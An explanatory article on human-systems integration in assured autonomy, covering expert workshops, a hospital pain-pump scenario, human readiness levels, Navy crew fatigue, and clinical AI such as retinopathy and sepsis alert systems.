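# Human-Systems Integration in Assured Autonomy: Team Member or Tool?

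## What assured autonomy is and why people are part of it

Assured autonomy is the effort to give people justified confidence in machines that act without direct human control in settings where a failure can kill. These machines include driverless cars, spacecraft, military drones and some hospital equipment. Almost all of them work among people who set their goals, monitor them and step in when something goes wrong. Assured autonomy therefore includes human-systems integration (HSI), the practice of giving human needs and limits the same weight as hardware and software throughout a system's life. Researchers disagree about whether to build these machines as team members or as tools. A team member has its own role and pursues a shared goal with others, and they depend on each other to reach it. A tool serves its user's goal and has no teamwork duties.

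### The basic terms

An autonomous system is a machine that performs a task for some period without direct human control. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss et al., 2020) treats autonomy as a behavior that many kinds of machine can show, so the same car may be autonomous on a highway but not in a parking lot. A system is safety-critical if its failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. A system can be autonomous without being safety-critical, like a robot vacuum cleaner, or safety-critical with almost no autonomy, like a simple drug pump.

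Automation is an older and simpler idea than autonomy. An automated machine gives fixed responses that its designers have worked out beforehand for each input. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described how programmers of his day had to foresee every alternative, because an unforeseen one halted the whole process. An autonomous system directs itself within limits that people have set, and it has to respond sensibly to situations that nobody foresaw.

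The border between the two is not sharp. *Panel Summaries and Notes*, by Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, records an exchange about it at an October 2019 workshop. One participant said that some missions have very stringent constraints. The safety engineer Philip Koopman asked whether a machine under such constraints was autonomous, since autonomy generally implies an open world, where designers assume from the start that they can't foresee everything that could happen. The physician Julian Goldman replied that anesthesia systems, in his own field, are autonomous within a closed system. The group listed the definition of autonomy among its unsolved challenges.

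Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated context. At the same workshop, Howard Shrobe, a computer scientist at MIT, tentatively defined assured autonomy as the expectation that a system trusted to make its own decisions will, with high probability, do what people expect of it and be able to explain those decisions. Ashley Llorens of Johns Hopkins University cited the dictionary definition of an assurance, a declaration intended to give confidence, and then defined an assured system as one that people can trust to satisfy agreed guarantees. Confidence needs to be justified because a declaration may be groundless and an expectation may be naive.

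The justification is an assurance argument, a structured case that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. The links need as much scrutiny as the evidence, because a valid test result may not support the safety claim. Under aviation software standards, for example, developers check whether their tests have exercised the code. Humphrey and colleagues note that a single test case can satisfy this check for a neural network (a program that learns its behavior from examples) while revealing almost nothing about whether the network classifies its inputs correctly.

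### The workshops of 2019 and 2020

The October 2019 meeting was the first in a series on assured autonomy. The Computing Community Consortium, a US body that helps computing researchers set common research goals, sponsored the series to identify obstacles to assurance, and Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin chaired it. Participants surveyed existing research at a second workshop in February 2020 and discussed draft findings at a third event. The resulting report by Topcu and colleagues carries the weight of expert opinion rather than of an experiment.

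The stated goal of assured autonomy is human-centered. Autonomous systems should be trustworthy, and they should also "amplify, augment, enhance, and empower" people. Topcu and colleagues also say that the best combination of human and machine should outperform the best human and the best machine, which is a demanding aspiration. Their claim that operators will leave a machine unused, distrust it or trust it too much if it is unreliable or opaque, or behaves unexpectedly, is better supported.

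They also found that assurance holds only in a context, because an assurance argument depends on the characteristics of the environment, the assumptions behind the reasoning, and a model of the faults and attacks that the system may face. If any of these changes, the argument may no longer apply, even if the system itself is the same. Topcu and colleagues therefore want engineers to verify systems provisionally and keep checking their assumptions after deployment, instead of designing, verifying and deploying a system once. They acknowledge that this is circular, because engineers cannot deploy such systems at scale without assurance and cannot complete the assurance until the systems are deployed at scale.

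People are a large part of the context. The 2019 panel on human-system integration, led by the psychologist Nancy Cooke, objected to the word "autonomy" because it suggests independence, which makes it easy for designers to forget everyone else involved. The panel described autonomy as interdependent and said that the need for communication and coordination grows as autonomy increases. Parties are interdependent when one's work requires or benefits from what another does.

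The claim came from Matthew Johnson, a member of the panel. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) explain it with the example of a musical duet. Two musicians playing a piece as a duet play the same notes as a soloist would, but they also have to coordinate, and either can ruin the performance. Some dependencies are strict, as when two parties share a resource, while others are opportunistic, such as a warning or a remark about something unexpected, which helps the work but isn't required for it. Johnson and Vera argue that smarter machines need more coordination, and cite as evidence that advanced airliners usually take pilots longer to learn than their predecessors did. They also cite a 2013 study in which commercial pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five.

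These examples make the claim plausible for aviation but don't establish it as a general rule, and Johnson and Vera themselves exempt the least complex systems. The idea was not new, either. *The Case for Teamwork* (2019), a letter to the magazine that published the article, replied that its signatories and many others had been arguing for it for three decades, with supporting theories and computational models.

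### The pain pump

At the 2019 workshop, Goldman illustrated interdependence with a scenario about patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), where a machine can kill. A patient recovering from surgery presses a button, and a pump delivers a preset dose of an opioid painkiller into a vein. Each dose is followed by a lockout during which pressing the button does nothing, usually for 6 to 15 minutes according to Fazio and Firestone (2020), in *Fatal Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA) Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression*. The patient is the other safeguard, because someone sedated by the drug will not press for more, as the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2019) points out.

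In Goldman's scenario, a nurse monitors a patient's blood oxygen from a desk. When the reading jumps, she runs down the hallway and finds that the patient has only gripped the bed or picked up a phone. After several false alarms, a family member presses the button while the patient is asleep. The alarm goes off again, but this time the nurse does not hurry, and by the time she arrives, the patient has died of an overdose.

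The scenario is invented, but it illustrates a real hazard that hospital staff call "PCA by proxy". The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority reports that well-meaning relatives and health professionals have caused deaths this way. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued an alert about it in 2004, according to PSNet's *Patient controlled analgesia by proxy* (2016).

The claim in the assurance argument for this pump is that it will not deliver a fatal overdose, and the evidence is that the dose and the lockout work as specified. That evidence supports the claim only if nobody but the patient presses the button. Once the relative presses it, the claim fails, even though every test result is still true. The argument also depends on the assumption that a nurse will come quickly when the alarm sounds, and the monitor's false alarms have made that assumption unreliable.

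Goldman's remedy is to monitor two signals at once. When both indicate trouble, the pump stops delivering the drug and the system calls the nurse. The workshop notes do not name the signals, but Fazio and Firestone recommend two that would work: blood oxygen, measured by pulse oximetry, and carbon dioxide in the breath, measured by capnography. One review of malpractice claims supports their call for continuous monitoring. In 42 percent of the cases, a nurse had checked the patient less than two hours before someone discovered that the patient's breathing was failing.

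Requiring two signals reduces false alarms but lets more overdoses go undetected. Suppose, for illustration, that each signal gives a false alarm in one check out of ten and detects 95 out of 100 real overdoses, and that their errors are independent. Together they will give a false alarm in only one check out of a hundred (0.1 × 0.1), but they will detect only about 90 overdoses out of 100 (0.95 × 0.95). Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a restless patient may disturb both sensors. Requiring both signals also delays the response until the slower one appears, and capnography can reveal failing breathing before blood oxygen drops, especially in a patient who is receiving extra oxygen. The devices must also agree on when things happened, and Goldman told the workshop that only 5 percent of medical devices have the right clock time. A designer might prefer to stop the pump on either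 signal but call the nurse only on both, because a needless stop leaves the patient in some pain while a needless alarm distracts the nurse.

A second pump could have the same sensors and automatic stop, but its software would also estimate how likely the patient is to be oversedated. It would show the nurse the estimate and the reasons for it, such as that breathing has slowed over the past ten minutes and someone has pressed the button three times since the patient last moved. When the signals conflict, the pump would prompt her for information the sensors don't provide, such as whether the patient responds to his name and who has been pressing the button, and her answer would change what the pump does next. Johnson and Vera include these abilities, knowing what information to share and when to request help, in what they call teaming intelligence.

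The first pump is closer to a tool. It carries out a rule for the nurse and requires only that she come. The second is closer to a team member because it and the nurse each use something that only the other can provide. Whether such exchanges are enough to make a machine a teammate is still contested, according to a review of earlier research in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026).

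The second pump is not necessarily safer. Engineers can test the first pump's rule almost exhaustively, but the second pump's safety depends partly on the nurse's answers, and she may be busy with another patient or take a relative's word that the patient is awake. Its designers have to decide what the pump does when she doesn't answer, and prompting her too often would bring back the problem that Goldman set out to solve. However, if one sensor slips off, the first pump may wait for a second signal that never arrives, while the second could alert the nurse that its readings no longer make sense.

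Keeping the original pump also carries risks. Goldman cited estimates of 210,000 to 440,000 deaths a year from preventable medical errors, and the safety panel concluded that withholding autonomy from hospitals creates safety risks of its own. However, Goldman called the data very soft, and the estimates cover medical errors of every kind, most of which no pump could prevent.

### Two senses of "team"

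The word "team" has two meanings in this field, and writers often switch between them without saying so. The design team is the people who specify, build and test a system. The operating team is the people, and on some views the machines, that carry out the work together. Cooke's panel used both senses within a few lines. It asked funding agencies to insist that experts on human-system integration belong to the team, meaning the people hired to develop the system. It also declared that assured autonomy needs to team with humans, which concerns how the finished machine behaves.

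For the pain pump, the design team might include software engineers, an anesthesiologist and a ward nurse. The operating team is the nurse on duty and the patient, together with the pump if machines can count as members. The relative belongs to neither team, yet his action decides the outcome. A nurse on the design team would have had a fair chance of predicting that action, whether the team was building a tool or a team member. The design team's makeup does not determine which of the two it builds, since even programmers who have never been on a ward can build something they call a teammate.

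### Symbiosis and augmentation

The choice between team member and tool is older than the field. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the teammate view to Licklider's paper on symbiosis and the tool view to a report by the engineer Douglas Engelbart, both from the early 1960s.

Licklider took his model from the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. He wanted people to think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own". He contrasted this with two other arrangements. In "mechanically extended man", the person supplies all the initiative and the machine only extends the arm or the eye. In his view, the designers of the large automated systems then coming into use had aimed for full automation and fallen short, leaving operators who were there more to help the machine than to be helped by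 it.

Tong calls Licklider's partnership co-equal, but Licklider did not go that far. In his 1960 paper, people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, at least in the early years, and they take over in the rare situations that the computer has no routine for. The computer does the routine work and has "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern recognition. Licklider expected that machines might one day surpass the human brain at most of its functions, but only after the period of symbiosis.

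Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set out to increase a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. His example is an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer that Engelbart calls a "clerk". The architect decides where the walls go, while the clerk redraws the view and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The name "clerk" implies a subordinate that is more than a simple tool, much as Licklider's colleague is less than an equal. Engelbart's unit of design was a trained person together with artifacts, language and methods of work, rather than the computer alone. He expected better results from improving these interacting parts together than from improving any of them in isolation.

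## Human-systems integration across a system's life

HSI is a way of managing large projects so that people, machines and methods of work develop together, as Engelbart wanted, from the first idea for a system until its retirement. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert report from the US National Academies, describes two aims for HSI: to get the best performance out of the whole system, including its people, and to keep down the total cost of owning it.

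According to SEBoK's *Human Systems Integration*, an entry in an online guide to systems engineering, most projects used to concentrate on the technology and rely on training to help people cope with it. The resulting systems were hard to use and maintain, and expensive to staff. The US Army was among the first to change this, with a program called MANPRINT in 1986. The practice continues, however, and the National Academies' committee has since written that training can never replace proper design and testing.

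HSI is easy to confuse with the specialties it draws on. On the hospital pain pump, a user-interface designer lays out the screen and buttons. A usability specialist measures how quickly and accurately nurses can program a dose. A human factors engineer uses knowledge of what people can see, hear, remember and lift to shape the alarms, procedures and equipment. All three could do excellent work and the pump could still fail because the ward has one nurse for twenty patients at night. HSI also covers staffing, and it requires someone to settle conflicts between the specialties. It coordinates their trade-offs without replacing their work, according to *Human Systems Integration*, an official page of the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense took in 2025).

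### Seven domains and a smaller crew

The Department of War divides HSI into seven domains. Manpower is the number of people a system needs, and personnel is the abilities and experience they bring. Training gives them any other knowledge and skills the job requires. Human factors engineering fits equipment and tasks to human abilities. Safety and occupational health covers injury and illness, while force protection and survivability covers survival in an attack or accident. Habitability covers living and working conditions, such as sleep, noise and food.

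A saving in one domain often creates a problem in another. Suppose a ship has 60 jobs, each of which takes ten weeks to learn, and that together they take 3,000 hours of work a week. With 60 sailors, each learns one job and works 50 hours. If the navy cuts the crew to 40, each sailor covers one and a half jobs on average, which takes 15 weeks to learn. Total training stays at 600 weeks, so the navy saves on pay and bunks but not on training, and it loses more training whenever a sailor leaves. Each sailor also works 75 hours a week unless automation takes over some of the work. Automating a third of the work would bring that back to 50 hours, but automating only a sixth would leave it at 62.5, and the manpower saving would then cause fatigue, which is a safety and health problem.

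The US Navy made a trade of this kind with the Littoral Combat Ship, a warship for waters close to shore. *Littoral Combat Ship*, a 2010 report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, lists a crew of 78: 40 to run the ship, 23 for its aircraft and usually 15 for its mission equipment. Because the crew was so small, the Navy was developing new approaches to personnel, training and maintenance. It hoped that minimal crews would lower operating and support costs, according to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014).

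As early as 2012, MarineLink's *Fatigue Afflicts US Navy LCS Crews* relayed a *Navy Times* report on a closely held Navy study. The study had found that the 40 sailors were overtaxed in port and exhausted at sea. Vice Admiral Tom Copeman, the head of the Navy's surface forces, acknowledged some fatigue. He said that the designers had intended the ship's automation to reduce the workload, and that a navy with a new type of ship has to learn the limits of its equipment and crew.

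Copeman had a point, because planners can't predict exactly which tasks will pile up on a new ship. But an HSI analyst can calculate without a sea trial how many hours a crew will have to work if part of the automation fails. The Navy could also have gathered its evidence in a different order. It planned to choose one of two designs for production in 2010, but sent the USS *Freedom* to Singapore in 2013, partly to collect data on manning and training.

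### From the first study to the latest update

The pain pump that estimates oversedation and asks the nurse questions is a smaller system and easier to follow through every stage. The first stage is a context-of-use study. The National Academies' committee defines the context of use to include the users, their activities, the division of work between people and machines, the range of situations that can arise, and the surrounding organization. It recommends watching people work and interviewing them. An observer who spent a few nights on the ward could well see a relative press the pump's button, which a written procedure might leave out. The study produces a description of the context, including the situations the pump will have to handle.

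The design team turns this description into requirements, which should be clear, short and complete. "The alarm shall be noticeable" is too vague to test, so the team could instead write "A nurse who is caring for another patient shall reach the bedside within two minutes in 95 of 100 trials." Software developers cannot meet this requirement alone, because it also depends on how many nurses are on duty and how far they have to walk. By the end of this stage, the team should have a test for each requirement.

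Next, the team allocates tasks. For example, the pump might stop the drug, while the nurse checks the patient and decides whether to restart the drug. The team makes a table showing who or what does each task and who takes over if that fails. The fallbacks deserve the most attention. If the pump's estimate fails, the nurse has to judge the patient's breathing herself, but she may be out of practice and may not have time. The committee warns that brittle AI, which can fail on data only slightly different from its training data, may unexpectedly leave people with new tasks.

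Users should try prototypes while the design is still easy to change. At first, college students or members of the design team can stand in for nurses. In a draft change to its standard on human readiness, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES (2023)) proposed no longer accepting such stand-ins once a project starts testing prototypes in realistic simulations. This makes sense for the pump, because someone who helped write its questions already knows what they mean. The team records the errors users make and the design changes that follow.

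A pump that works well in ordinary use may still fail near the limits of what it can handle. If a dangerous combination of readings occurs once in a thousand uses, there is about an 82 percent chance that it will not occur in 200 ordinary trials (0.999^200 ≈ 0.82). Testers therefore have to create such cases. They can detach a sensor, feed the pump conflicting signals, have someone other than the patient press the button, or call the nurse away while the pump is waiting for her answer.

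They also measure out-of-the-loop recovery time, which is how long the nurse takes to understand the situation and regain control. As a comparison, nurses without the pump's estimate should handle the same cases, because people working with AI sometimes perform worse than people working without it. This stage identifies the pump's limits and the recovery time for each condition in which a person has to take over.

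Developers may keep updating the pump every few weeks after its release. The committee wants users to test each update beforehand, particularly if it changes what the system displays or how it behaves. The tests should show how easily users can anticipate and detect unexpected behavior, and how easily maintainers can correct it. For instance, an update that raises an alarm threshold may leave the screen unchanged but make every alarm more urgent than nurses have learned to expect. Developers keep a log of changes and their effects on people's work, and users report strange behavior to an incident repository, which someone has to analyze regularly. The committee expects some surprises anyway, and says researchers still need to define which software changes are big enough to require new tests.

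### Measuring readiness and contracting for the work

Program managers need to know how far the human side of a project has progressed. Engineers have long used nine readiness levels for technology, which run from basic research to a product in use. HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), usually cited as ANSI/HFES 400, provides a parallel scale for the human side. The American National Standards Institute approved the standard in September 2021 (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2022), and that edition is still current.

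| Human readiness level | What the project has completed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic study of the relevant human characteristics, performance and behavior |
| 2 | Human-centered concepts and design guidelines |
| 3 | Requirements that support human performance and people's interaction with the technology |
| 4 | Modeling, tests of parts of the job, and comparison of design options |
| 5 | Evaluation of prototypes in realistic simulations of parts of the job |
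| 6 | Demonstration of the mature design in a high-fidelity simulation or the actual environment |
| 7 | Full tests in the operational environment with representative users |
| 8 | Tests and approval of the finished system in mission operations |
| 9 | Successful use across the full range of operations, with systematic monitoring of people and system together |

The two scales match level by level. At level 4, as Sandia National Laboratories explain, engineers test components in a laboratory while human factors specialists do comparable laboratory work on how people will use them. According to Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield in *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design*, a human systems expert on the design team answers a set of questions for each level (39 in total for the first four), estimates the project's rating and gives reasons for it. Engineers rate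 the technology separately, and managers see both ratings when they decide what to fund next.

In one example from Handley and colleagues, human readiness is five levels behind technical readiness, which signals a growing risk unless the program spends more on the human side. They note that such a gap can open when a program takes an existing technology into a new context of use. A mature product can therefore be unready for its next customer even if it hasn't changed.

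The Johns Hopkins laboratory describes an Army technology that was not ready for human use. The Army found that the analysis of users' tasks was incomplete and that important functions were hard to use. Nobody had required that a soldier be able to carry the equipment. A project following the scale should have completed the analysis and added the requirement by level 3, before anyone built a prototype.

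How much the scale improves finished systems is less certain. Handley and colleagues report that it worked well in an Army software program, but one program without a comparison is weak evidence, and they call for more research on the benefits. Two of the three researchers work at institutions that helped to lead the scale's development. The scale's main attraction is that a single number is easy to communicate, but a manager cannot tell from that number whether the problem lies in the screen or in the staffing, so the reasons behind the rating are more useful than the rating itself.

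HFES 400 measures progress, whereas SAE International's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (SAE6906A, 2023) identifies the HSI work that contractors plan and carry out on US defense programs. It covers design, development, testing, production, use and disposal, but not the government's own HSI duties. More than 100 defense practitioners helped develop the first edition after Navy studies had shown the need for an industry standard. SAE International published that edition in February 2019 and the current revision in December 2023. Each requirement has its own number so that a program can adapt the standard to its type and complexity. This lets small projects skip unnecessary work, but it also lets rushed projects drop work they need.

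### What machine learning changes

Most earlier work on requirements assumed software that performs the same way every time, even if badly, so engineers could establish the conditions under which it met its requirements. The National Academies' committee argues that machine learning, in which a program derives its behavior from examples, undermines this assumption. Many trained networks do give the same answer whenever they receive exactly the same input, but a good result on one input is weak evidence about the next, even when the two look almost identical to a person.

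The committee calls these hidden limits blind spots. One Tesla mistook the moon for a stoplight, which was fairly harmless. Others crashed into a tractor trailer or a barrier, killing their drivers. The committee attributes the danger to blind spots combined with human inattention. Although HSI specialists could not have listed every object the software would misread, they could have predicted that drivers' attention would wander when the car seemed to manage by itself, because researchers have studied people's use of automation for decades. A safety analysis that relies on an alert driver therefore needs evidence of drivers' alertness after an uneventful hour.

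A system may also get worse without any change to its software. Concept drift occurs when the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct outputs changes over time. Suppose the pain pump was trained to recognize oversedation from one opioid, and the hospital then switches to another. If the same breathing rate indicates a different level of danger with the new drug, the pump's estimates will be wrong even though its sensors and code work properly.

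The committee's example is a military system that learned to find targets from old images and must then find them in a new region. Many specialists would call this a change in the inputs rather than in the relationship, but either way the old test results no longer apply. The committee found in 2022 that the Defense Department had no system for periodically checking its AI for drift or for telling operators how well the AI suited the problem at hand. It recommended that the Air Force create an AI maintenance workforce, similar to the one for aircraft, to look after the data, check accuracy and decide when a model needs retraining.

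Engineers already assess systems for usability, operational suitability and sustainability, and the committee extends all three to AI. Usability requires that the AI's limits be apparent to its users. Operational suitability requires someone to track drift and misuse, and to map which other activities would suffer if the AI failed. Sustainability requires someone to notice when conditions have changed enough that the AI needs retraining.

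The committee adds two properties, auditability and passive vulnerability. Auditability means that people can document and examine the data and models behind a system to find bias or drift. An auditor of the pain pump might ask whether the training data included patients on extra oxygen, and nobody can answer unless the developers kept records from the start. Passive vulnerability is exposure to attackers who alter the surroundings instead of breaking into the software. Researchers got a Tesla to drive at 85 miles per hour instead of 35 by putting a small piece of tape on a speed sign. Guarding against such tricks becomes another task for the operators, so it affects manpower and training as well as computer security.

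In *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, Yalim and Handley (2025) propose building these concerns into the readiness scale. Under their plan, a project passes a level only if it meets both a technical and a social criterion. Their example is a model that reads records of equipment failures and ranks repairs by urgency.

At level 1, developers identify the records the model needs and study how engineers and managers interpret them. At level 3, they choose candidate models, design experiments to compare them, and decide how to tell staff that a repair is urgent. Paired criteria would stop a team from treating high accuracy as proof of readiness. However, as Yalim and Handley recognize, the plan is less suited to systems that keep learning after release, because a system that meets both criteria may later fail one.

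### An accurate detector in Thai clinics

The best-known failure of this kind in medicine involved a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. The program was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions, but the National Academies describe it as unusable in the Thai clinics where Beede and colleagues (2020) studied it. Several features of the clinics and of the work there, discovered only in the field, kept it from performing effectively.

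The accuracy tests showed that the program could recognize the disease under test conditions. Concluding that it would also help patients in a working clinic required assuming that the clinic resembled the test in every way that mattered. Handley and colleagues describe this as a gap on the readiness scales, in which a technology is mature but the people and places that will use it are new.

A context-of-use study would probably have caught part of the problem. Before anyone installed the program, observers could have compared the clinics' rooms, equipment and patient flow with the conditions of the accuracy tests. They would have had more trouble predicting how the program would change the staff's work, because nobody was using it yet. A trial with a few nurses in one clinic could have revealed that, but it would have caused a delay. It is mostly in hindsight that we can tell which local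 details were decisive, and the developers could not have learned which ones to fix from a study that flagged every difference between a laboratory and a clinic.

This led Beede and colleagues to call for field research with users before and alongside the technical tests. They found that nobody required developers to evaluate AI systems in real settings and that few did so by custom. The committee contrasts the Thai case with research by Singer and colleagues (2021) on machine-learning systems that succeeded in health care, whose developers had gone back and forth with users throughout. This is encouraging, but a study of successes cannot show how many projects consulted their users as closely and still failed.

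### Practice in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the committee found that AI developers often did not follow good HSI practice and that context-of-use studies were uncommon. One reason was that much AI came from research laboratories and from industries such as cars and consumer apps, where HSI was not customary. Official policy has advanced since then. On August 1, 2025, the Department of Defense announced in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* that it had adopted HFES 400. Chris DeLuca, its director of specialty engineering, said the department had previously been unable to quantify the maturity of a program's HSI work.

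Ratanaphruks (2026), in *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop*, examined ten US defense software programs and concluded that they put HSI policy into practice unevenly. She scored each program on five dimensions, using public sources such as press releases and official reports. Programs with more modern contracts and more contact with users tended to have better outcomes. One of the weakest programs was DCGS-A, an Army intelligence system that frustrated its users so much that they preferred commercial products.

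Ratanaphruks, a consultant to defense contractors, finds that modern contracts are associated with higher total scores, but the type of contract is part of the score, which weakens the finding. Her comparison of working practices with outcomes is more informative, but it rests on ten programs, and the newer ones have had less time to receive bad reports. She presents the results as associations rather than causes. An Army artillery system is an exception that supports her caution. It did well with traditional contractors because soldiers and human factors specialists took part in its development.

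The study provides only limited evidence about AI because Ratanaphruks did not compare AI programs with other software. One of her highest-scoring programs, TITAN, is an AI-enabled ground station for intelligence and targeting. She also cites Raven Sentry, an Army AI tool for warning of attacks in Afghanistan, whose developers worked closely with its users. These two favorable examples show that AI programs can follow HSI practice, but they are too few to show that most do.

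Her explanation for the gap between policy and practice applies to AI as much as to any other software. When the government's request for bids doesn't mention human factors, a company that includes the work anyway raises its price and may lose the contract. Formal reviews may also come too rarely to influence software that changes every few weeks. In traditional defense firms, human factors engineers usually work in systems or safety departments, where they check designs for compliance and have little say in shaping them.

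## Who should design an autonomous system

Employing a human factors engineer does not ensure that a design team uses her knowledge. Specialists on a multidisciplinary team each work on a separate part of the system, while those on an interdisciplinary team change each other's requirements. Suppose a programmer sets the hospital pain pump to sound an alarm whenever the estimated chance of oversedation reaches 20 percent. On a multidisciplinary team, the human factors engineer accepts that setting and designs a clear screen for the alarm. On an interdisciplinary team, she works out that one nurse could not answer so many alarms, and either the programmer changes the setting or the hospital changes the staffing.

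Writers use "multidisciplinary" and "interdisciplinary" loosely. The National Academies committee asks for "multi-disciplinary" teams, but it wants joint work that specialists cannot do separately, which is interdisciplinary work. A project's records show the difference better than its staff list does. If no requirement ever changed because someone from another field objected, the team was probably multidisciplinary, even if it called itself interdisciplinary.

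### Four kinds of competence

The committee lists four areas of expertise for teams that study people working with AI: computer science, human factors engineering, sociotechnical science and systems engineering. It puts computer science at the core because computer scientists create the underlying technology, and says the exact mix depends on the research question. The list is for researchers, but teams that build products can lack the same expertise. Hospital software that warns of sepsis provides an example of a gap in each area. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in US hospitals.

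A team without computer scientists, who know how a model can exploit its data, may let it learn from the wrong data. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. It performed poorly in several outside tests. One possible reason is that it used antibiotics as a predictor, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could "predict" what a doctor had just noticed. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's performance fell from 87 percent to 53 percent when it was tested only on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. To spot this problem, a team needs someone who understands models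 and someone who knows when doctors order drugs, and they have to talk to each other.

A team without human factors engineers, who study attention among other things, may make an alarm repeat too often. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports a physician's complaint about a sepsis alert that followed fixed rules at a US hospital. The alert prompted the physician to reorder a blood test every time a patient's chart was opened, even if someone had already recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

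Sociotechnical scientists study how technology interacts with organizations, rules and working habits. Without them, a hospital may misuse its records of dismissed alarms. Several clinicians told Henry and colleagues that regulators might use the systems that raise these alarms to standardize care even when a clinician disagreed, and that patients might be overtreated as a result. If managers count every dismissed alarm against the doctor, doctors have a reason to confirm alarms they don't believe, and their confirmations are no longer good evidence that the alarms are right.

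Systems engineers examine how all the parts fit together, including parts outside the software. The *Archimedes Workshop 2024 Workshop Report* (2024), from SERC, a systems engineering research center that works with the US Defense Department, argues that engineers must measure the behavior of most AI-enabled systems at the level of the surrounding organization as well as the algorithm. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria within that hour and before their blood count was available. Before anyone decided to rely on the model for early warning, a systems engineer would have asked how quickly the laboratory could deliver blood counts.

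None of the four groups is medicine or nursing, so a team could have all four competences without including a clinician. The problem with the antibiotics suggests that this would be a serious omission for a sepsis alarm.

### One alarm, from a clinician's need to a test

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic health record. Its developers trained it on five years of data from three hospitals. Henry and colleagues describe the history of its alarm threshold, which shows how clinicians can change a design.

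Developers often judge sepsis software by how early it identifies patients, but the clinicians needed to be able to check an alert against the patient's symptoms. Under the guidelines, they should start treatment when they see specific symptoms. If an alert arrives before any appear, the doctor cannot verify it, and may dismiss it and trust the next one less.

Clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team told the developers this early on, and the developers changed the setting. The version at this hospital sent an alert only when a patient had both a high risk score and a sign that an organ was failing.

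The display lets the doctor confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. The pause is useful because many cases are uncertain at first, and without it a doctor would have to guess or ignore the screen. The page also lists the measurements in the model and stars the most important ones. Nurses have their own section for assessments, but only clinicians with the authority to order treatment can order it there.

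From November 2017 to March 2018, the developers ran TREWS only in the emergency department, where they checked the software and refined the model and how it fitted into the workflow. They then extended it to all inpatient units. They attended staff meetings and added a button for questions and feedback.

The new requirement calls for a different test, because counting only hours of warning would penalize the delay that clinicians had asked for. The team must also measure whether clinicians respond. Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89 percent of 31,591 alerts, and for 53 percent within an hour. With most comparable systems, either users respond to 6 to 45 percent of alerts or the hospital needs dedicated staff to handle them.

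The delay is a drawback, because a patient with a failing organ has already lost time. Henry and colleagues think waiting probably made clinicians more willing to accept the alerts, but they did not compare TREWS with a version that alerted sooner. Their evidence for this effect comes from interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at one hospital, and some of the researchers had helped develop the system.

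A threshold that works in one hospital may also fail in another. Wong and colleagues found that Epic's second model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases at a threshold score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold, so each hospital needs people who can set and test its own.

Clinicians can have this kind of influence without joining the design team. Exchanges between developers and users shaped the successful tools that Singer and colleagues studied, and *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a field study in a heart and lung surgery intensive care unit, recommends repeated rounds of design and feedback. Both studies support frequent contact, but neither shows that a clinician needs a permanent place on the team. A permanent member can object before a decision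 is final, whereas clinicians who are only consulted often see the result afterward. But one nurse on the team may know only her own ward, and regular visits to several wards would show developers more variety.

### Should funders require human-systems experts?

At the 2019 workshop, Nancy Cooke's panel asked that funding agencies require HSI experts on every team. In the discussion recorded by Humphrey and colleagues, Missy Cummings, then at Duke University, said that every proposal should have to include someone who works on the human in the loop. Matthew Johnson replied that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had just issued a call with that requirement, but Cooke said that this wasn't exactly true.

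Topcu and colleagues take a milder position in the final report of the workshops. They recommend interdisciplinary teams and early attention to people, and they ask research sponsors for a network of institutes on autonomy, but they don't propose a staffing rule.

The main argument for a rule requiring human factors work is that every bidder would have to pay for that work. Companies that now include it unasked would no longer have the price disadvantage that Ratanaphruks described.

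Adding a half-time specialist to a project with four full-time staff still raises the payroll by about an eighth if salaries are equal. That is little compared with the cost of redesigning a product that nurses refuse to use, but a lot for a small project that aims to prove a theorem about a control algorithm. Julian Goldman, the physician who described the pain pump, told the workshop that projects and their reviewers need a defined scope before they can bring in the right expert. A sensible rule would therefore cover projects that build something for people to operate and exempt purely mathematical ones.

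There may also be too few trained people. One workshop participant called this a "pipeline problem" and wanted more programs that combine fields. Topcu and colleagues cite a survey on aerospace autonomy with 132 responses, split about equally among universities, industry and government. About 80 to 90 percent of industry and government respondents saw an urgent need for graduates with a background in autonomy, but only 30 percent were confident that new hires were prepared. Academics ranked machine learning as the most important topic, while employers were more concerned about safety, cybersecurity, system integration and certification.

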